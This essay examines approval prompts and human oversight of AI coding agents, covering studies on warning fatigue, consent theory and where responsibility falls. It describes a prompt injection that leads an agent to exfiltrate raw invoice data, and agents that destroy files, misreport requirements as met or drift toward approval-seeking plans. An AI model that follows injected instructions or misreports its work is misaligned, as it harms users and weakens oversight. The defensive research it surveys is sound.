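Combining these methods can cover some of the gaps. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox. It allows expected internet addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and it uses automated review for requests to cross the sandbox boundary. The developer could similarly let the agent edit and test freely in a sandbox, use automated review for most other requests, and require her own approval for publishing, a decision only she can make. She would then answer perhaps one prompt instead of forty. Protecting the sample invoices would still depend on the reviewer's judgement, unless she kept a backup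 outside the agent's reach.

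## What an approval prompt should show

Suppose the developer has set up her agent to ask her only one question about the invoicing library, whether it may publish version 2.0. If the prompt leaves out the upload address, she can read every word and still unknowingly approve an upload to the public site. Getting her attention and giving her the right information are separate problems. A polymorphic design may get her to look at a command she doesn't understand, and a clear explanation won't help if she clicks before reading it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the people who checked agents' finished work ran their own tests but sometimes misread the results.

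### Approving a command without seeing its effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed or leaked users' files, or could have done so. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A few involved both problems. People mostly publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures can't show how often an uninformative prompt leads to harm.

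In one of the researchers' examples, an agent asks to run "cargo build", the usual command for building a Rust program. The command also runs scripts included in the packages the program uses. If an attacker has tampered with one of those packages, its script can read the developer's SSH key, a file that lets her log in to other computers, and change her command-line settings. The prompt shows only a routine build command. Similarly, approving "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever the script contains.

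Long commands cause a different problem. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it proposed a script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched the file for both words. Its longest command in their tests was 330 characters. Codex also offered to stop asking about "sed -i", which would have let it edit any file with that command.

The agent can't always supply the missing information, because it may not detect what a command did. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

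### A forbidden result from allowed steps

Sometimes even a full description of an action is not enough, because the harm depends on what the agent did earlier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent then takes these steps:

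1. It reads the invoices, as it must to do the job.
2. It reads a supplier's note, in which an attacker has hidden instructions.
3. Following those instructions, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv".
4. It asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor.

The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name looks normal. She could examine the last request closely and find nothing wrong. To see the problem, she has to connect the attachment with the raw rows and with her own instruction, which she may have given an hour earlier.

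A complete log contains all of these facts, but the user has to find the relevant lines herself. Hossain and colleagues propose a display that finds them for her. It quotes her original instruction and gives the exact file and recipient. A statement above the buttons describes the combined effect, beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and links to the supporting log entries. The display doesn't indicate whether the action breaks her rule.

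To produce the statement, a separate program records what the agent actually does and keeps an ancestry for each file. If the agent writes a new file z after reading files z₁ to zₖ, the program applies the rule

ancestry(z) ⊇ ancestry(z₁) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(zₖ).

The new file's history includes the history of everything that went into it, so renaming or copying the invoice rows doesn't hide where they came from. The rule is deliberately cautious, so even a file of totals has the raw rows in its history. The program must therefore consider how the agent derived the file as well as what the agent read.

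### The experiment on stating consequences

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer reviewed 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description (conventional prompt) | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
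| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 percentage points from the first row to the last, and about 22 of those points came from giving people more information. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% is statistically uncertain. After adjustment, the researchers estimate that stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence is therefore stronger for showing the facts than for arranging them this way.

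People also took about twice as long to answer the best display as the conventional prompt, and they found it more demanding. They refused 17 of 120 harmless requests with it, compared with 10 of 120 with the conventional one. Half of the requests were malicious. In ordinary use, where malicious requests are rarer, people would probably catch a smaller share of them because of the prevalence effect.

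Stating the consequence did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short for these cases, and that a small diagram of how the file was produced might work better.

Every statement in the experiment was correct, but a real program would sometimes miss a violation. In a separate test on 120 violations, the researchers' program detected 107, missed 7 and reported incomplete evidence for 6. If it misses one, the user may see a reassuring statement instead of a warning. The researchers want a further study with deliberately wrong statements to find out whether people notice.

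A program this accurate could also block actions without asking anyone. When the researchers used it this way, one agent caused unauthorized effects in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52. The program also stopped a few legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest asking the user only when the program lacks evidence. In their test, this happened at only 8 of 240 checkpoints, counting harmless ones.

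A more specific statement may also work better. In a study described on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, people ignored warnings that a page "might harm your computer" but paid attention when the text described malware that would steal their bank details. The evidence is mixed, though, because the more specific text of Chrome's redesigned certificate warning hardly changed behavior. For the invoicing library, a specific prompt would show the address and state that anyone on the internet could download the company's code.

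### Histories that look reasonable

Showing more of an agent's history can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

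In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

The second study compared ways of summarizing the history. People recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the price there.

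For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements to the full history and put a green check mark next to each requirement the agent had met. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% and 73%. But when people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. With so few participants, even the time saving could be due to chance.

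The researchers suspect that the check marks contributed to this false confidence. They based the marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by using an independent record and leaving the verdict to the user. In their experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better when they saw a statement of the consequence than when they saw the log, but none of the statements they saw were false.

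These participants were checking finished answers, so they could take several minutes and look things up. Someone answering an approval prompt usually wants to get on with the task. She may also want a choice other than yes or no. The developer, for example, might want a button that sends the library to the private site instead. In the first study, several people wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) likewise lists meaningful control as a requirement for effective oversight, along with understanding the system, seeing what it does and being able to intervene in time.

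### Making people handle the important text

Even a well-written prompt fails if people dismiss it unread. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested dialogs that held back the risky button until the user had waited or interacted with the most important line of text. Participants thought they were reviewing online games. One game seemed to need a plug-in, and an imitation Windows dialog gave the plug-in's publisher as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

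| Dialog | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% |
| Publisher highlighted, five-second delay | 60% | 31% |
| User moves the mouse across the publisher's name | 56% | 36% |
| User retypes the publisher's name | 60% | 32% |

With the ordinary dialog, the false publisher name made almost no difference to installations. The other designs roughly halved installations from the false publisher and barely affected those from the genuine one, though the result for the mouse-movement design was not statistically significant.

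Typing the name did not guarantee a good decision. Of the 96 people who had to retype "Miicr0s0ft", 31 installed the software anyway, and only 8 of those 31 failed to identify the false name afterwards. Most of them had apparently noticed the false name but didn't understand the danger well enough to stop. In earlier trials, people who did this often said their antivirus software would protect them.

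A longer delay isn't necessarily better. In a second experiment, the researchers doubled the delay on a permission request to ten seconds. The share of people who granted a dangerous permission fell from 27% to 19%, but the share who granted a harmless one also fell, from 36% to 24%. The extra wait seems to have discouraged people from continuing without helping them tell the requests apart. The groups were small, with fewer than 40 people each.

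### How well these dialogs survive repetition

In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people answer the same dialog as often as they could for two and a half minutes. A line that had only counted the dialogs then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The first time this happened, 14% of people who saw the ordinary dialog followed the instruction, as did 15% of those who saw it brightly highlighted. More people followed it when they had to move the mouse across the line (58%), wait (59%), or retype the line (73%).

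*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) varied the number of repetitions. With the ordinary dialog, heavy repetition cut the share of people who noticed the change to a third. The two designs that made people interact with the text showed no such decline. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of the experiment and got a less encouraging result. The table shows the percentage of people who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared.

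| Dialogs seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Mouse movement, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Mouse movement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

After 20 repetitions, the mouse movement still worked more than twice as well as the ordinary dialog, but it had lost some of its effect. People can learn the gesture as a routine, just as they learn where to click. In the 2013 experiment, the median time for the gesture fell from 37 seconds on the first attempt to under five seconds with practice.

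Busse and colleagues also tested whether people are more careful when they have something to lose. Some participants could build up a bonus of 50 cents, which they lost if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. They answered wrongly less often than people without a bonus, by 12 to 14 percentage points. An agent's user has her own files at stake, so she may be more careful than a tester on a borrowed machine. But the participants had read in advance which messages would cost them money.

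If an agent's approval prompt asks the user to retype some text, that text would have to be something the user can judge, such as an email's recipient or the word "public" for an upload, rather than a random code as in number matching. Typing also takes too long for routine commands, so designers should reserve it for rare and serious actions.

### Whether the action can be undone

Knowing whether she could reverse a mistake helps a user decide how closely to read a prompt. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell how reversible the harm was, 40% of it was permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to reverse. The command alone often doesn't show whether a mistake would be reversible. Deleting a file may be harmless if the project's history contains a copy, but it may permanently destroy the developer's latest work if she hasn't saved it there.

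The prompt also has to appear before the action causes damage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop has no meaningful control if they see the wrong evidence or see it too late. For reversible actions, though, a designer can let the agent act first and then show the user the result.

Zhong and colleagues built a system that does this for files. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them, and it lists the files that each command created, modified or deleted. It asks in advance only about actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret. In the "cargo build" example, the developer would see no prompt for the build itself. When the hidden script tried to read her SSH key, a prompt would name that file, and she could refuse without understanding the script.

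The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. After seeing the list of changes, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. It accepted the changes in the other 3, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 ordinary file tasks, the system needed 0.4 user answers per task on average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. A program answered in place of a user in these tests, so they don't show whether people judge the new prompts better.

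This system would have kept the sample invoices safe until the developer reviewed the changes, though she would still have had to notice their deletion in the list. It could not have undone the upload, so a prompt for publishing should warn her that other people may keep copies even if she later removes the library.

### How many careful answers fit in an hour

At the median times in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a person who did nothing else could answer

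3,600 ÷ 16.3 ≈ 221 conventional prompts an hour, or 3,600 ÷ 33.2 ≈ 108 with the consequence stated.

The developer who complained to Salerno and colleagues about clicking every ten seconds was getting 360 prompts an hour, too many to read even in the shorter, conventional form. Reading forty prompts in an afternoon would take about 11 minutes in the conventional form and 22 minutes in the better one, plus the time needed to get back to other work.

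The prompt that states the consequence catches more harmful actions, but each catch takes more reading. The table uses the experiment's catch rates of 45.0% for the conventional prompt and 75.8% for the prompt that states the consequence. It also uses the earlier illustrative base rates of one harmful prompt in 2,000, one in 320 with a sandbox, and one in 20.

| Prompts per harmful action | Reading per catch, conventional | Reading per catch, consequence stated | Extra reading per additional catch |
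|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 hours | 24 hours | 30 hours |
| 320 | 3.2 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 20 | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 18 minutes |

The last column shows the additional reading time per additional harmful action caught. If one prompt in 2,000 is for a harmful action, the better prompt is worth its extra time only when a typical harmful action would take more than about 30 hours to repair. If one in 20 is, the threshold falls to 18 minutes. The prevalence effect would probably make the top row worse. Designers who want users to spend half a minute on each prompt therefore also have to remove most of the harmless ones.

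## Whether an unread approval counts as consent

However well designers write approval prompts, users will approve some of them unread. The third premise is that such an approval neither catches harm nor expresses the user's will. Anthropic's trial supports the claim about harm, since most testers approved a plainly dangerous command. The claim about the user's will depends on what consent is, which philosophers and lawyers have debated mainly in medicine and data protection.

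### Two senses of informed consent

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that "informed consent" has two quite different meanings.

In the first sense, consent is an autonomous authorization. A patient gives one when she largely understands the treatment, nobody else controls her decision, and she intentionally permits the doctor to go ahead. A patient who submits because the doctor seems to be in charge has assented without authorizing anything. She must also understand that by authorizing the treatment, she gives the doctor the authority to carry it out and accepts some responsibility for the result. This requires far more than the technical authorization that any click gives.

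In the second sense, consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina law under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. A person can also autonomously authorize a procedure without consenting to it under the rules. In another of their examples, a 19-year-old decides after careful thought to give a kidney to her twin sister, but her state requires patients to be 21 to consent to surgery.

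Approval prompts follow a rule of this second kind. The program treats a click as consent even if the user hasn't read the prompt, but such a click normally isn't an autonomous authorization, because the user doesn't know what she is permitting.

An unread approval falls short of consent when the user doesn't understand what she is approving, and reading is only the usual way to understand it. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a doctor who needs an operation may understand it without any explanation. Similarly, a developer who has just told her agent to run the tests may know what the next prompt is for without reading it.

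Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, but they accept that the concept could cover any substantially autonomous authorization.

### Three users

Anna asks an agent to tidy up a software project. The agent shows her 200 prompts, she approves them all without reading them, and every action happens to be harmless.

By the program's rule, she has consented 200 times, but she hasn't autonomously authorized the individual actions, because she doesn't know what they were. If she decided at the start to let the agent do whatever the task required, she gave one broad authorization, and her clicks only kept the agent running. That authorization wouldn't have covered buying software the task didn't need, even though she would have clicked to approve the purchase. If she made no such decision and clicked only to get rid of the boxes, she is more like the patient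 who submits to the doctor.

Anna's clicks protected nobody. If one prompt in 2,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, the chance that 200 prompts include no harmful one is

(1 − 1/2,000)^200 ≈ 90%.

Most people who behave like Anna will therefore come to no harm, but this is luck and doesn't show that their approvals work as a safety check.

Ben thinks carefully before he starts and sets one standing rule, that the agent may change anything inside the project's folder but may send nothing out of it. He sees no prompts. Faden and Beauchamp allow for broad authorizations, in which one person lets another act within general guidelines, so Ben can consent to actions he never sees. If only a click on each action counted as consent, he would be in Carol's position.

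A user's consent extends only as far as his understanding. Suppose his rule for an agent forbids sending out his files but doesn't forbid deleting them, and the agent deletes a folder of sample invoices that has no other copy. If he had thought about deletions and accepted the risk, he consented to this one in a general way. If deletion never crossed his mind, his rule gave the agent the power to delete the folder, but he didn't agree to that use of it. If the program enforces the rule, it stops the agent from sending out his files but doesn't protect the invoices from deletion.

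A change in US law shows the same weakness. Video services once needed a customer's consent each time they disclosed what she had watched. After lobbying by Netflix, Congress allowed a single two-year consent to cover every video. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that people who consent in advance may not think of the particular videos they would rather keep private (Solove, *Murky Consent*, 2024).

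Clare reads her prompt carefully. It describes an upload to her company's private site, but the upload goes to a public one. Nobody authorized the public upload, since Clare agreed only to a private one, but the program's log will show that she approved it. Her careful reading didn't prevent the upload, but software that checked the real address could have.

| User | Autonomous authorization | Consent to each action, if only a click counts | Protection |
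|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | At most, of the task as a whole | Yes | None from her clicks |
| Ben | Yes, of the kinds of action he considered | No | Against whatever his rule forbids |
| Clare | Not of the action that ran | Yes | None from her reading |

Faden and Beauchamp suggest judging consent rules partly by how often they accept consent that isn't autonomous or reject consent that is. A rule that counted only clicks on individual actions as consent would give the wrong result for all three users. Institutions may have practical reasons for a rule that departs from autonomous authorization, but Faden and Beauchamp say the rule's defenders must justify it.

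### How stricter rules can weaken consent

One response to Anna's behavior would be to require more explicit consent from her, with a separate request for each purpose. European data protection law has tried this. In *The crisis of consent*, Schermer, Custers and van der Hof (2014) warned while the EU was still negotiating its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that stricter requirements would make consent less effective. They argued that the existing requirements already led to "consent desensitisation". As anecdotal evidence, they mention online terms that asked people to transfer their immortal souls to a company called Gamestation, to which 88% agreed, though by clicking to accept they had hardly authorized the transfer.

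Ten years later, Solove described a similar problem under the GDPR, which requires a separate opt-in for each purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, concedes that people who get many requests every day may stop reading them, but leaves the solution to the companies that ask for consent. The usual American approach, in which a company posts a privacy policy and treats silence as agreement, requires even more reading. Solove cites a 2008 study that estimated that reading privacy policies would take about 201 hours a year.

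Solove also worries that an explicit opt-in can embolden companies because it looks like clear permission. Anna's 200 clicks look like clearer permission than Ben's single rule, although he gave the matter much more thought.

Solove limits the argument to privacy. A website that asks for personal data often profits when people agree, and they may never find out what happened to the data. An agent, by contrast, is doing the user's own work, and she may soon notice if it deletes the wrong file. She therefore has more reason to pay attention, but she still gets too many requests.

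The European Commission proposed a remedy for cookie banners in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal acknowledges "consent fatigue and the proliferation of cookie banners". The Commission wanted to make websites obey a browser signal, so that a user could state her preference once, much as Ben did. Solove doubts that a general setting can handle decisions that depend so much on context, and points out that an earlier signal, Do Not Track, became irrelevant.

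The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and dropped the browser signal. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council would instead exempt six uses of cookies from consent, such as counting a site's visitors, and make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. The exemptions resemble a sandbox that removes routine prompts, and the waiting period resembles the limits on repeated login requests. The privacy group noyb had already blamed lobbying by the tracking industry for governments' resistance to the browser signal.

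None of this is law yet. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that.

### Consent through trust in a process

People validly consent to many things they haven't read. An airline passenger doesn't inspect the maintenance records, because she trusts the people and rules that keep aircraft safe. Even Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorize a doctor to make all her medical decisions. On this view, Anna didn't need to examine 200 actions to consent to them, as long as she had good reason to trust whatever kept them harmless.

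Miller and Wertheimer (2011) go further in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* and reject the view that consent is valid only when it is an autonomous authorization. In their model, valid consent depends mainly on whether the party asking for it treated the other person fairly and responded reasonably to that person's agreement. Schermer and colleagues build on this model when they look for alternatives to explicit consent. The model shifts attention from what Anna was thinking to how the company that built her agent behaved.

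Solove proposes something similar for privacy law. Most consent to data use would count as "murky" and would give a company only weak, revocable permission. The company would also have duties to ask for consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and avoid unreasonable risks.

A trustworthy process for agents would have to meet similar standards. The agent would have to stay within what the user could reasonably expect from her request, so it couldn't buy a lounge pass just because the trip involved an airport. It would have to serve her interests, not those of a company that earns a commission on the pass. She would also have to know that she was relying on the process. If a company tells its users that their approvals keep them safe, they haven't knowingly agreed to rely on the process instead.

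The process would also need to be reliable, and users can't tell from their own experience whether it is. Even if Anna somehow learned that all 200 of her actions were harmless, the true rate of harmful actions could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or about three in the next 200, because at that rate a run of 200 harmless actions would still happen about 5% of the time. She needs evidence from someone who has tested many more actions. Published tests of automated review provide some, but they still show substantial misses, so trusting it is more reasonable when mistakes are reversible or someone else will cover the loss.

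Defenders of frequent prompts can also argue that even an unread prompt gives the user a chance to stop the agent. Anna might glance at the screen at the right moment, or remember that she hasn't made a backup. This chance has some value before an irreversible action. But if nothing in the prompt alerts her to the danger, she is no more likely to stop the agent at the dangerous moment than at any other. A stop button would give her much the same chance without 200 interruptions, though it wouldn't hold each action until she answered.

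The third premise is therefore too strong. An unread approval doesn't show that the user wants the particular action, but it can carry out a broader decision she made freely. Whether it does so depends on that earlier decision and the process she relied on, and another click doesn't strengthen either.

### Who is responsible

If authorizing an action means accepting some responsibility for it, Anna's responsibility depends partly on whether her clicks were authorizations. If one of the 200 actions she clicked to approve was harmful, her click alone would not make it her choice. She might still be to blame for carelessness, in the way a driver who fails to look can be to blame for a crash without having agreed to it.

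In *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, Corren (2023) argues that asking consumers for consent shifts burdens from companies to individuals, who have to gather the information, make the decision and eventually bear the liability, in the name of giving them control. An approval prompt can do the same when a company builds an agent that sometimes makes dangerous mistakes and expects the user to find them.

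The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even though she had little control over what happened. Clare fits the term well, since she did everything she could and her name is still in the log. Anna fits it less well because she could have read the prompts. But a company that knows how rarely people catch dangerous commands can't reasonably treat her click as proof that someone checked.

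Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers, the organizations that deploy agents, and users should share oversight, but that nearly all of it now falls on users. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe and anticipating its consequences. They also argue that relying on agents gradually erodes the skills this requires. The fall in the catch rate during Anthropic's trial fits their account of fatigue but doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. Some of their evidence for skill loss comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

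They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents to win approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favor confident, simplified plans that discourage scrutiny. Unread approvals would then make later approval prompts less informative.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorize while following a plan in progress.
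- Better explanations may solve the problem. They agree in part, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface can fully relieve the fatigue of a long session.
- Better-aligned agents may make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that different users may want conflicting things.

The last objection applies more strongly to safety checks than to consent, because even a flawless agent would need its user to tell it what she wants.

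Proposed remedies include enforced breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and barring anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. A company can arrange this for its staff, but someone using an agent alone at home has no colleague to take over, so the work would have to shift to the developer. Data & Society likewise treats oversight as a responsibility that those who build and deploy agents should share.

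EU law already gives developers part of this responsibility for some systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires them to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret and override the system's output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent would not.

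Article 14 was due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The change took effect in July 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Article 14 will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were no more careful with their approvals than the others. The duty to make effective oversight possible is more demanding, and a developer who knew that reviewers approved nearly everything without reading it would have trouble showing that an approval prompt alone fulfilled that duty.

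### Users who switch prompts off

About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts off, and there is a good case that these users have made their choice. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, points out that people's consent to data use is often not meaningful, but that overriding their choices to protect them denies them freedom even more directly. Someone who switches prompts off after considering what the agent could damage has given a better authorization than Anna, because that person made one real decision instead of 200 empty ones.

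But if her only alternative was forty prompts an afternoon, the choice may show that she dislikes interruptions without showing that she is willing to lose a database. Solove similarly argues that people who don't want to think about privacy may still care about it. The choice would be better evidence of the risks she accepts if she could also pick a well-designed sandbox or a reviewer whose error rates she knew.

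A user's choice to switch off approval prompts doesn't excuse the company from building a safe product. Faden and Beauchamp hold that someone who authorizes an action takes responsibility for its consequences on the assumption that the other party carries it out without negligence. The user accepts the ordinary risk of mistakes, but not a defect that the company knew about and left in place.

A user can't accept risks on behalf of other people. Schermer and colleagues give the example of someone who consents to a friend taking the Queen's crown. Taking it is still theft, because the crown didn't belong to the person who consented. Likewise, a developer who lets an agent work on a shared database without approval prompts has accepted the risk to her own work, but not the risk to her colleagues' work.
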